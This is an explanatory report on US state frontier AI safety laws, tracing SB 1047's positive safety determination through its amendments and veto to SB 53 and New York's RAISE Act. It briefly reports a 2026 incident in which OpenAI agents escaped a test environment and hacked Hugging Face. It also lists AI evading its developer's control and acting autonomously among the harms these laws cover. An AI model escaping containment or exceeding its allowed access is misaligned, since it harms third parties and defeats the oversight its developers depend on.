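# US state laws on frontier AI: from SB 1047's positive safety determination to published safety frameworks

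## What these laws regulate, and the kinds of assurance a law can ask for

US state laws on frontier AI place safety duties on the companies that build the general-purpose AI models trained with the most computing power. California enacted the first, SB 53, in September 2025. New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Illinois also had a law by October 2026, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Congress has not passed a similar law, and the Trump administration has opposed the states' efforts.

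The state laws grew out of SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. As first drafted, it would have required developers to determine whether they could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities in their models. If they could, the bill called this finding a "positive safety determination." Legislators removed that test, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the amended bill. The later laws mainly require developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report certain incidents. People disagree about how much assurance of safety these requirements give the public.

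### Frontier models and the compute threshold

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (statute text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A foundation model is one with broad training data, general output and the ability to adapt to many different tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, defines a frontier model the same way.

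An operation here is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. The threshold counts the total number of operations over the whole of training, not their speed. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, and ten thousand such chips at full speed would need about 116 days. The total includes any fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) and reinforcement learning (training by reward) that the developer does later, so a model can pass the threshold after its first training run.

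The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the order's threshold as the reference point for most of the state bills. Computing power stands in for the developer's resources and for the model's capability, which is hard to measure and doesn't change in any particular way at 10^26 operations. One California Legislature analysis included the argument for SB 53 that the threshold leaves out small firms, because companies training at this scale spend hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer can also work out before training begins whether a model will cross the threshold. SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definition, taking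 into account whether developers can tell in advance if a model will meet it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

Compute is still an imperfect proxy for risk. Newsom objected in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones SB 1047 covered. The Chinese company DeepSeek strengthened his point in January 2025 with R1, a capable model that reportedly cost only $6 million, although CSIS notes that the whole effort's computing costs seem to have been much higher. The California legislature acknowledges in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and may then need further legislation.

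Other drafters tried to include capable models trained with less computing power. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the first version of SB 1047 also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks as one above the compute threshold. The European Union sets its upper threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and lets its AI Office designate individual models below it. These broader rules make it harder for a developer to know in advance whether its model is covered.

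In practice, the compute test's weak point is that outsiders can't easily verify it. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 in May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more fell between 10^25 and 10^26. Developers seldom publish their training totals, so the count of three is better read as a minimum.

California and New York add a revenue test to the compute test. Their most extensive duties apply to a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

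### The harms in view

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both aim at "catastrophic risk", and the definition has two parts that must both hold. One concerns size: a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The other concerns cause. The incident must involve a frontier model doing one of these things:

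- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Most of what people complain about in AI therefore falls outside these laws, including a biased hiring tool or a chatbot that gives one person lethal advice. The cyberattack clause excludes conduct under human oversight, so it does not cover a criminal who directs a model step by step through a break-in. The statutes also exclude information that is already publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, and they do not count a fall in share prices as property damage. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models is broader and covers large-scale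 manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

Because of these limits, SB 53 did not cover a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

### Safety cases, safety plans and test reports

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It differs from the documents people most often confuse it with.

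Under the operator's safety plan, staff will inspect the cable every month, replace it at a set degree of wear, and stop the cars when the wind passes 60 kilometres an hour. The test report gives the measured strength of a cable sample, which broke at six times the heaviest expected load.

The safety case starts with the claim that the cable car is acceptably safe for 30 passengers per car on this route in winds below 60 kilometres an hour. The argument is that the cable will not snap, since it began with a sixfold safety margin and wears slowly enough for monthly inspections to catch the wear before that margin is gone. If the motor fails, a separate brake holds the cars. Evidence supports each step, and a critic can challenge any of them. For example, a critic might object that the laboratory tested a new cable, and that nobody knows how ten winters of ice affect an old one.

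Staff could follow the plan fully and still run an unsafe cable car if nobody had shown that monthly inspection is frequent enough. The test result could be accurate even if nobody had examined the brake. Only the safety case commits someone to the view that the safety measures and test results are together sufficient to judge the cable car safe.

The "frontier AI framework" that SB 53 requires is a plan in this sense. The transparency report that accompanies a new model is closer to a test report, because a large developer must summarise the results of its risk assessments in it. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act requires a safety case. SB 1047's positive safety determination was closer to one, because the developer had to reach a conclusion about the model itself.

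### Five questions to put to any of these texts

SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act called the developer's plan a "safety and security protocol", while SB 53 calls it a "frontier AI framework". The bills and laws can be compared using five yes-or-no questions.

1. Must the developer publish its plan? Publication lets outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did. It need not be complete: SB 53 permits redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.
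2. Must the developer follow its plan? Without such a duty, a published plan is a statement of intent. Under SB 53 a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework is liable to a penalty.
3. Must the plan be adequate by an outside standard? A California Legislature analysis of a 2025 version of SB 53 put the matter plainly: the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans". On those terms a company can write an undemanding plan, keep to it and stay within the law.
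4. Must the developer conclude that the model is safe enough? The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited the deployment of models posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, so a developer had to form a view before release. SB 53 has no such bar. It requires a developer to describe how it reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy, and leaves open what the review must find.
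5. Does anyone independent check? The advocacy group behind Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that SB 53 provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". Enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

A law can require independent audits without requiring anyone to judge whether a model is safe. In 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added annual third-party audits to SB 53, to begin in 2030, though the final law left them out. The independent auditors would have assessed whether a developer complied with its own protocol, so a developer could have passed an audit with a weak protocol. Conversely, a developer could conclude that its model is safe without anyone outside the company seeing the reasoning.

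### How a state bill becomes law, and who enforces it

California's legislature has two houses, the Senate and the Assembly. A bill goes first to committees on its subject, where much of the rewriting happens. The bill's author can offer changes, or the committee can approve the bill on condition that it changes. *CA SB1047* (2024), LegiScan's record of the bill, shows both. Wiener amended SB 1047 on 20 March 2024, and on 2 April the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it, with further amendments, by nine votes to none. If the full house passes a bill, the other house repeats the process, and the first house must agree to any changes the other makes.

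One bill number can refer to several quite different texts, so a statement about what SB 1047 required means little without a date. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions of the bill between 5 June and 22 August 2024 alone.

The governor then signs or vetoes the bill. A vetoed bill becomes law only if two thirds of each house vote to override. Newsom had until 30 September 2024 to decide on SB 1047, according to Morgan Lewis' *California’s SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements* (2024), published before the bill's final vote.

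New York's governor can also sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass a second bill, called a chapter amendment, changing it on agreed terms. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how Governor Kathy Hochul did this with the RAISE Act. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The chapter amendment repealed the whole article that Hochul had signed in December 2025 and replaced it with a new one.

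In both states the attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for a civil penalty. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. The amended RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and it gives private citizens no right to sue under it. It also gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. Large developers must file a statement with an office in that department, naming their owners and contacts, and pay a share of its costs. After notice and a hearing, the office can act against a developer that operates in New York without a current statement, files false information or fails to pay on time. Other laws also apply. When California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack,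 he invoked the state's general Unfair Competition Law, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

### Main events, February 2024 to late 2026

- 7 February 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047 in the California Senate.
- April 2024: The amended text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) makes the positive safety determination optional.
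- 21 May 2024: The Senate passes SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, according to Tech Policy Press (2024).
- 28 August 2024: The Assembly passes an amended SB 1047.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes the bill, on the date in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024).
- 7 January 2025: SB 53 begins its passage through the California legislature.
- June 2025: Experts whom Newsom commissioned after the veto publish the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.
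- June 2025: New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act.
- July 2025: An Assembly committee adds third-party audits to SB 53; legislators later remove them.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- 11 December 2025: President Trump orders a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.
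- 19 December 2025: Hochul signs the RAISE Act, subject to the agreed changes.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- 27 March 2026: Hochul signs the chapter amendment that replaces the RAISE Act's text.
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI announces that its AI broke into Hugging Face, as reported in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).
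- 23 July 2026: Two members of Congress introduce the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would limit new state duties on AI developers.
- 22 August 2026: OpenAI wants California to expand SB 53's safeguards, reports Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.
- By 22 October 2026: Illinois has enacted SB 315, which makes third-party evaluation compulsory.
- 16 November 2026: California's attorney general sues OpenAI, the subject of the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).
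- 19 November 2026: A sponsor of the FRONTIER Act publishes an outline under which more protective state laws would survive.
- 1 January 2027: The amended RAISE Act is due to take effect.

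## SB 1047 as first drafted: the positive safety determination

A positive safety determination was a developer's finding that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a seriously dangerous capability or came close to having one. This finding exempted the developer from most of the bill's safety duties. Without it, the developer could still train the model, but only after putting safeguards in place.

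The test was in the bill Wiener introduced on 7 February 2024 and in his amended version of 20 March. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis for the 2 April hearing, summarises the March version. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a print of 8 April, gives the exact wording and marks small changes to two definitions but none to the test. The California Legislature's redlined *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows that an amendment later in April made the test optional and renamed it the "limited duty exemption". In June the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed removing it.

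### What counted as a hazardous capability

The bill's term for a dangerous capability was "hazardous capability". A covered model had one if someone could use it to enable any of these harms in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without a covered model:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties;
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones;
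- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously in ways that would be crimes if a human did them;
- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity.

No model at the time was thought to be large enough to be subject to the test. Wiener told the committee that the largest models so far had probably used about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold. He said safety testers had found no hazardous capabilities in those models, but had found warning signs that much larger ones might have some.

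The dollar figures made the definition hard to test against. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported the bill, told the committee that $500 million of damage would be "extremely challenging to practically assess in preliminary testing". A laboratory test can show whether a model finds and exploits a flaw in a copy of a power company's software, but not what the resulting blackout would cost. The institute wanted the threshold removed for cyberattacks and autonomous crime.

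Another difficulty was that the test compared a model with having no covered model at all. Suppose ten covered models can all run a payroll, and a criminal uses one of them to manage the staff who are building a bomb. That model made his work easier than it would have been with no covered model, although any of the other nine would have served as well. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who defended the bill against most of its critics, raised this problem in *Q and A on proposed SB 1047* (2024) and proposed comparing each model with other covered models already known to be safe.

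### The margin for safety and later modifications

A model that fell just short of a hazardous capability failed the test, because the developer had to allow for "a reasonable margin for safety". The bill did not specify how wide the margin should be.

The developer also had to account for changes that other people might make to the model after training. The bill listed further training, access to tools or data, the removal of safeguards, and combination with other software. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

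Suppose, for example, that testers ask a new model for help with ten steps that a novice would need to produce a dangerous virus. The model refuses every time, but this doesn't help the developer because someone could remove the refusals. Once the testers train the refusals away, the model gives useful help with four steps. After they fine-tune it on virology papers and connect it to laboratory design software, it helps with six. The developer must then judge whether six is comfortably below the level at which an attack becomes significantly easier, and whether a better-funded group could get the model to help with nine.

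The bill put no limit on how much later training the developer had to consider, and set no date after which new techniques stopped counting. It also drew no clear line between modifying a model and building a new one. The duties fell on the original developer, and a company that started from someone else's model did not have to make its own determination. Mowshowitz saw a loophole, since a company could take an existing open model, train it far beyond its original size and leave the responsibility with the first developer. He suggested that a model should count as new once the extra training reached 25 per cent of the computing power used to train the original or 10^26 operations, whichever was lower.

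### Certifying a model before training

Before training a covered model, a developer had to determine whether it could make a positive safety determination. The model could not be tested before it was trained, so the developer had to predict what it would be able to do.

The bill let a developer make the determination by comparison if its planned model would score lower on all relevant benchmarks than a suitable reference model and would not have greater general capability. The reference could be a model outside the bill's scope that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or a model that already had a positive safety determination. The February version required only the lower benchmark scores, and the condition on general capability was added later.

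This route would have favoured companies behind the leaders. The first company to reach a new level of capability would have had no stronger model for comparison. Once it had tested its finished model and made the determination, competitors training weaker models could have relied on that result. If the leader's determination later proved wrong, the competitors' determinations would have lost their basis, and the bill had no specific rule for that case.

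A developer that made the determination had to send a certificate to the Frontier Model Division, a new office the bill would have created within the state's Department of Technology. The developer had to state the basis for the determination in the certificate, under penalty of perjury. In the bill's operative text, the words "under penalty of perjury" appear only in the clause on determinations made before training, not in the clauses on later certificates.

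Unlike the February version, the March version protected developers that made good-faith errors. Such a developer remained in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the duties it had avoided. The clause did not cover errors discovered more than 30 days after training ended.

A developer could not rely on an "unreasonable" determination, meaning one that was inaccurate because the developer had ignored a foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in its tests. A risk or weakness counted as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, the US AI Safety Institute, the Division or certain testing and standards bodies had identified it by the time of release. Because the wording did not require them to have published it, a determination could have been unreasonable because of a weakness that a competitor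 had found and kept to itself.

### Training and releasing a model without a determination

The committee's staff expected most developers to be unable to make the determination before training. These developers would have gone through the following steps.

1. Before training, the developer secured the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and built in a way to shut it down promptly.
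2. It wrote a safety and security protocol, gave the Division a copy and put senior staff in charge of carrying it out. The protocol had to set out the planned tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and the results that would justify a positive safety determination.
3. It did not begin training if there remained an "unreasonable risk" that someone, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause one of the listed harms.
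4. After training, it tested the model. If the results now supported a positive safety determination, it sent the Division a certificate with its reasons, methods and results, and the remaining steps fell away.
5. If they did not, it had to add reasonable safeguards before release, including measures to prevent people from building dangerous versions of the model. It also had to make the model's actions traceable as far as reasonably possible.
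6. It held the model back if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.
7. Each year after that, its chief technology officer or a more senior executive certified that the company was complying. The certificate had to describe the model's hazardous capabilities and assess the risk that the protocol was insufficient.

The release duties were hardest on developers that publish their models' weights, the numbers produced by training, which let anyone with suitable hardware run or alter the model. A developer that keeps its weights private can maintain filters and close the accounts of people who misuse the model, but it can do neither for copies other people hold once the weights are published. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) argued that liability should rest with the person who intends harm, since a developer cannot foresee or block every use. Mowshowitz accepted that the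 bill might one day limit how capable an openly released model could be. He thought this followed from treating published models like any others, because their safeguards cannot survive publication.

Developers also had to report safety incidents to the Division within 72 hours of learning of them. Some incidents had to be reported even for models with a positive safety determination. Reportable incidents included sustained unsafe behaviour that no user had requested and unauthorised use of a hazardous capability. The theft or escape of a model's weights was reportable only if the model had no determination. CalChamber objected that the bill never defined "unsafe", so developers would have to guess what to report.

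### The Frontier Model Division and the penalties

The Frontier Model Division would have received the developers' certificates and protocols, reviewed the annual certificates and published summaries of its findings. It would also have issued safety guidance, published anonymized incident reports, advised the attorney general on possible violations and set up a system for accrediting outside reviewers. It could have charged developers fees to cover its costs.

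The bill did not give the Division the power to approve or reject a model or to overturn a determination, and a developer did not have to wait for an answer after filing its certificate. If the Division disagreed with a determination, its main recourse was to advise the attorney general, who could sue. It had some influence over the protocols, since they had to meet any further criteria in its guidance.

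The bill mentioned third-party audits only "as appropriate", and its supporters wanted stronger oversight. The Future of Life Institute argued that large technology companies "should not be grading their own homework" and asked for audits by the Division or by independent reviewers the Division had certified. The committee's staff agreed that independent audits might be critical because oversight would require so much technical knowledge. CalChamber objected that the Division's remit was already too broad and that its tests might conflict with federal ones.

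A court could fine a developer up to 10 per cent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation, and up to 30 per cent for each later one. For a model with $100 million in non-labour costs, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million, compared with SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation. A court could also order the developer to delete the model and its weights, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The wording did not attach that condition to the fines, so a developer could have been fined for lacking a protocol before anyone was hurt.

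### How close the test came to a safety case

Like a safety case, the positive safety determination required a conclusion about the model and a stated basis for it, but it differed in the arguments a developer could use.

A developer could make a determination only on the grounds that its model lacked a hazardous capability. In a safety case, a developer might admit that its model could help design a pathogen, then argue that filters, monitoring and checks on customers made the risk acceptable. A developer could not use that argument to support a determination, because it had to assume that someone might remove the safeguards. The determination also had to hold across all uses and settings, for anyone who obtained the model and anything they might do to it.

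A developer without a determination could make a broader argument in its protocol. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that, if the developer followed it, either the model would have no hazardous capability or the safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harm. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the protocol had to explain "how it is adequate".

The developer wrote the protocol before training, so it was not a full safety case for the finished model. At release, the developer had to decide whether an unreasonable risk remained, but it did not have to write down its reasoning or send it to anyone. The annual certificate came closer to a safety case because it included the developer's assessment of whether the protocol might fail. But the Division would have set the filing date, which could have fallen months after release.

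The public would have seen little of this. The bill required developers to give their protocols to the Division, not to publish them.

### The dispute over proving a negative

Opponents argued that no developer could show before training that a model would lack a dangerous capability. A coalition of industry associations led by CalChamber told the committee that the bill created "a perpetual catch-22" because a company needed to train a model to test it, but could not start training until the company had made the determination.

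The committee's staff replied that this misread the bill. They said a developer had to find out whether it could make the determination, but one that could not was still allowed to train its model once it had put the safeguards and the protocol in place. The bill's text supports their reading.

Wiener and his opponents largely agreed that a company at the frontier was unlikely to be able to make the determination before training. In his explanation of the compute threshold, Wiener wrote that "without testing it is impossible to rule out" hazardous capabilities in the next generation of models. Requiring the determination before training still had some purpose, because it made sure that the leading companies had security and a means of shutdown in place before anyone knew what their models could do, while sparing companies training weaker models these precautions.

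The objection is stronger after training. Testing can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but a model's failure at a dangerous task may only mean that the testers did not find the right method. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary that defended the bill, acknowledged that the capabilities of advanced language models are "quite difficult to fully elicit" and that good testing practice was still developing. The allowance for later modifications made the problem worse, since the developer also had to consider methods it had not tried.

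Defenders answered that the developer only had to exclude the possibility "reasonably", which did not require the certainty that CalChamber had called "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". The rule on unreasonable determinations helped define that word by tying the developer's responsibility to problems that others had already identified. A developer that had dealt with every known weakness in its tests would have had a good defence even if its model later proved dangerous.

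The comfort this gave would have depended on the courts. The committee's staff thought the bill relied on reasonableness in so many places that its meaning was uncertain, and they called the duty to follow outside guidance "arguably overly vague". That guidance included "industry best practices", which the industry had not yet settled. Brookings notes that a later version of the bill said "reasonable assurance" did not mean full or practical certainty. The March version had no such explanation.

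Critics used their strongest language about the perjury clause. Under California law, as Brookings explains, perjury requires a person to state something as true while knowing that it is false, so Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, was wrong to promote the claim that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener replied that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury", and that neither were incorrect predictions about a model's performance. Perjury convictions are also rare because intent is hard to prove, though some critics still feared that an ambitious prosecutor might misuse the clause. The clause would more likely have made executives reluctant to certify an uncertain judgement when they could take the other track without that risk.

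The bill's defenders also relied on that other track for their main reply, that failing the test led to duties and not to an automatic ban. This was true, but a developer could still have to stop, because the bill barred both training and release where an unreasonable risk remained, and the available safeguards might not have been good enough for a sufficiently capable model. Mowshowitz accepted this consequence. He wrote that if users could always get around a model's safeguards, the bill might in effect cap AI models' capability at some unknown level above GPT-4, and that anyone who thought development should continue regardless had good reason to oppose it.

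## How SB 1047 was amended, passed and vetoed

Between April and August 2024, legislators shifted SB 1047 from testing the model to testing the developer's conduct. They made the positive safety determination optional, softened its wording and then deleted it. They also added compulsory audits, which the first draft lacked. The last row of the table shows the enrolled bill, the final text that both houses passed.

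| Text | Determination that the model lacks a hazardous capability | Standard the developer had to meet | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March | Developer must decide before training whether it can make one | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" | "As appropriate" |
| 16 April | Optional before training; renamed "limited duty exemption" | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 5 June | Optional before training | "Provide reasonable assurance" | Unchanged |
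| 18 June (committee proposal) | Deleted | Reasonable assurance of no unreasonable risk | Certificate needed before release, from 2028 |
| Enrolled bill | Deleted | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk | Every year, from 2026 |

### An optional test and a softer standard

The 16 April print of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) says that a developer "may" determine before training whether its model qualifies for an exemption, where the March text had "shall". CalChamber had complained two weeks earlier that the compulsory version trapped developers. The amendment made clear that a developer could train without first making the determination. It changed little else, because a developer that skipped the determination took on the same duties as one that could not make it. As the bill stood in early June, a developer without an exemption also had to test the finished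 model well enough to show whether it qualified.

The April print also shortened the list of outside guidance that developers had to follow. It dropped the standards of standard-setting bodies and the practices recognised by academic and nonprofit experts. It kept guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Frontier Model Division, as well as the practices of other developers. These changes made the duty less vague and gave more weight to the industry's own practices.

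The bill still contained the words "reasonably exclude the possibility" when the Senate passed it on 21 May. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on 5 June, replaced them with "provide reasonable assurance" and added that this did not mean full or practical certainty. A developer that had tested its model thoroughly could give reasonable assurance while admitting that some untried method might still bring out a dangerous capability. Under the older wording, a prosecutor could have cited that admission as evidence that the developer had not excluded the possibility.

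The June text also narrowed the bill's reach:

- A model now had to cost more than $100 million in computing power as well as exceed 10^26 operations. The clause covering cheaper models with similar performance disappeared.
- A capability counted as hazardous only if the harm would be much harder to cause without a covered model that lacked an exemption. This was close to the comparison with known safe models that Mowshowitz had proposed.
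- Anyone who fine-tuned a model with more than 25 per cent of its original training compute had made a new model, and the first developer no longer answered for it.
- The duty to be able to shut a model down no longer reached copies that other people held under a standard, non-negotiated licence, such as those common for open models.

Open-model developers had worried most about the shutdown requirement, since they cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. CalChamber called the amendments important steps for the open-source community, but it found the licence exclusion hard to interpret and still opposed the bill.

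### The Assembly committee deletes the exemption

On 18 June the bill came before the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, whose staff proposed abolishing the exemption. In the California Legislature's analysis for that hearing, they called it confusing to ask about a model before the model existed, and they quoted CalChamber's "catch-22" argument with approval. The Senate committee's staff had rejected that argument in April as a misreading, and it had become weaker since then because the question was now optional. CalChamber got the clause removed, but the resulting bill imposed more duties on developers, because everyone above the threshold now had to write a protocol and assess their model's risks.

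The Assembly staff also argued that the bill treated all models above a certain size as inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them. In the same analysis, they conceded that models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be "completely harmless". Their answer was to let the Frontier Model Division revise the compute threshold from 2027.

Some people who favoured regulation regretted the deletion. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, complains in an added note that the deletion made the bill more costly "while not improving safety". The extra cost fell mainly on companies behind the leaders, which could no longer gain an exemption by comparing their model with a stronger one. Such a company now needed a protocol, a means of shutdown and eventually an auditor, even for a model that nobody thought dangerous. It could still argue in its protocol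 that the model was too weak to do serious harm, but even a successful argument no longer exempted it from any requirement.

Deleting the exemption had some safety benefit because it protected against developers misjudging their own models. The state could not overturn an exemption, so a developer that made this mistake might have trained and released its model without the security measures or the shutdown capability. Nobody could say in 2024 how often developers would make this mistake.

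The committee tightened the bill in other places. The existing text told developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Staff worried that this only asked developers to try, so they replaced it with a prohibition. They closed a loophole that would have let a developer copy its own model onto other hardware and treat the copy as exempt. They also made audits compulsory. From 1 January 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The committee weakened Wiener's text on one point by dropping the ban on starting to train a model while an unreasonable risk remained. The enrolled bill does not include that ban either.

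Two of the problems the staff raised had no good solution. One was how to exclude harms that people could cause without the model. The staff noticed that the existing definition might not cover a robot that stabbed people, because its maker could have stabbed them without it. They replaced the existing wording with an exclusion for harm caused by publicly accessible information, but admitted that this information might have come from another advanced model.

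The other was fine-tuning. In the committee's version, the original developer remained responsible until someone else fine-tuned the model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the minimum for the original training. The staff doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range of fine-tuning. OpenAI had reported that its models' behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of words). According to leaked figures, which the staff warned might be unreliable, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens. If those figures are right, someone can alter a model with about one 65-millionth of the amount of data used to train it.

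### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

Wiener made the last large set of changes in August. Calvin explained them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout, because models can behave unexpectedly and developers cannot foresee every harm.

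Reasonable assurance depends on how safe the model is, whereas reasonable care depends on what the developer did. Suppose a developer runs every test its competitors use and hires outside experts to attack the model, but the virology results are still ambiguous. The developer cannot give reasonable assurance that the model is free of unreasonable risk, but it may well have taken reasonable care, because the test for care is whether a reasonable person in its position would have done as much.

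Reasonable care is the usual standard in negligence law. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* reassured developers that nobody would have to "prove" anything under this standard. The bill listed what a court should consider: the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these was conclusive. The comparison with competitors would have put pressure on a company that did less than the rest, but would also have given a careless company a partial defence if its rivals were equally careless.

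Calvin presented most of the other August changes as answers to complaints from industry, academics and open-source developers:

- To meet fears of premature enforcement, fines would apply only to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.
- Perjury disappeared from the bill. Certificates became "statements of compliance", subject to the existing law on false documents.
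- The Frontier Model Division disappeared too, after complaints about overhead. The existing Government Operations Agency took over the thresholds, the safety guidance and the rules for auditors, under a nine-member Board of Frontier Models.
- Developers had to publish redacted protocols and audit reports, which they would previously have sent only to the Division.
- A person who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning someone else's model would never count as its developer.
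- Developers had to record their specific tests before release, and no longer had to name them before training, because testing proceeds by trial and revision.

The change to testing had a drawback that Calvin did not mention. Earlier versions of the bill required developers to state in advance which test results would be good enough, but after August they could decide this once they had seen the results.

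Many of the amendments followed suggestions from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. Wiener accepted enough of the suggestions, though not all, to win the company's cautious support. The enrolled text ties fines to harm or an imminent threat but puts no such condition on injunctions, so the attorney general could have asked a court to stop a dangerous release beforehand. It does not support the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog's claim that the amendments loosened liability so that the attorney general could seek only an injunction, and only after a catastrophe.

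### The bill that reached the governor

The enrolled version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Developers would have calculated these costs at average market prices for cloud computing, so falling prices would have raised the effective compute threshold. For example, if 10^26 operations cost only $80 million, a new model would have needed about 1.25 × 10^26 operations to be covered.

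Before training, a developer had to secure the model, be able to shut it down, and write and publish its safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out a testing procedure, the conditions for a shutdown, and protections that would meet the duty of reasonable care. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

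That ban also covered use inside the company, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. The law firm Foley (2024) had pointed out that the July version mentioned only commercial and public use, which left it unclear whether the ban covered companies' in-house models.

The enrolled bill would have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2026. The auditor would have checked compliance with all the developer's safety duties under the bill, including the duty of care and the ban on release, not just whether the developer followed its own plan. The enrolled bill started audits two years earlier than the Assembly committee had proposed, but it no longer required a certificate for release. The state's binding rules for auditors were not due until a year after audits would have begun.

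The developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign a statement of compliance for the attorney general within 30 days of first release and every year after that. The statement had to give the outcome of the capability assessment and estimate the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent critical harm.

Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The enrolled bill defined this as an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways:

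- a model acts autonomously in a way no user requested;
- someone steals or misuses the model's weights, or the weights escape or leak;
- technical or administrative controls fail critically;
- someone uses the model without authorisation to cause or materially enable critical harm.

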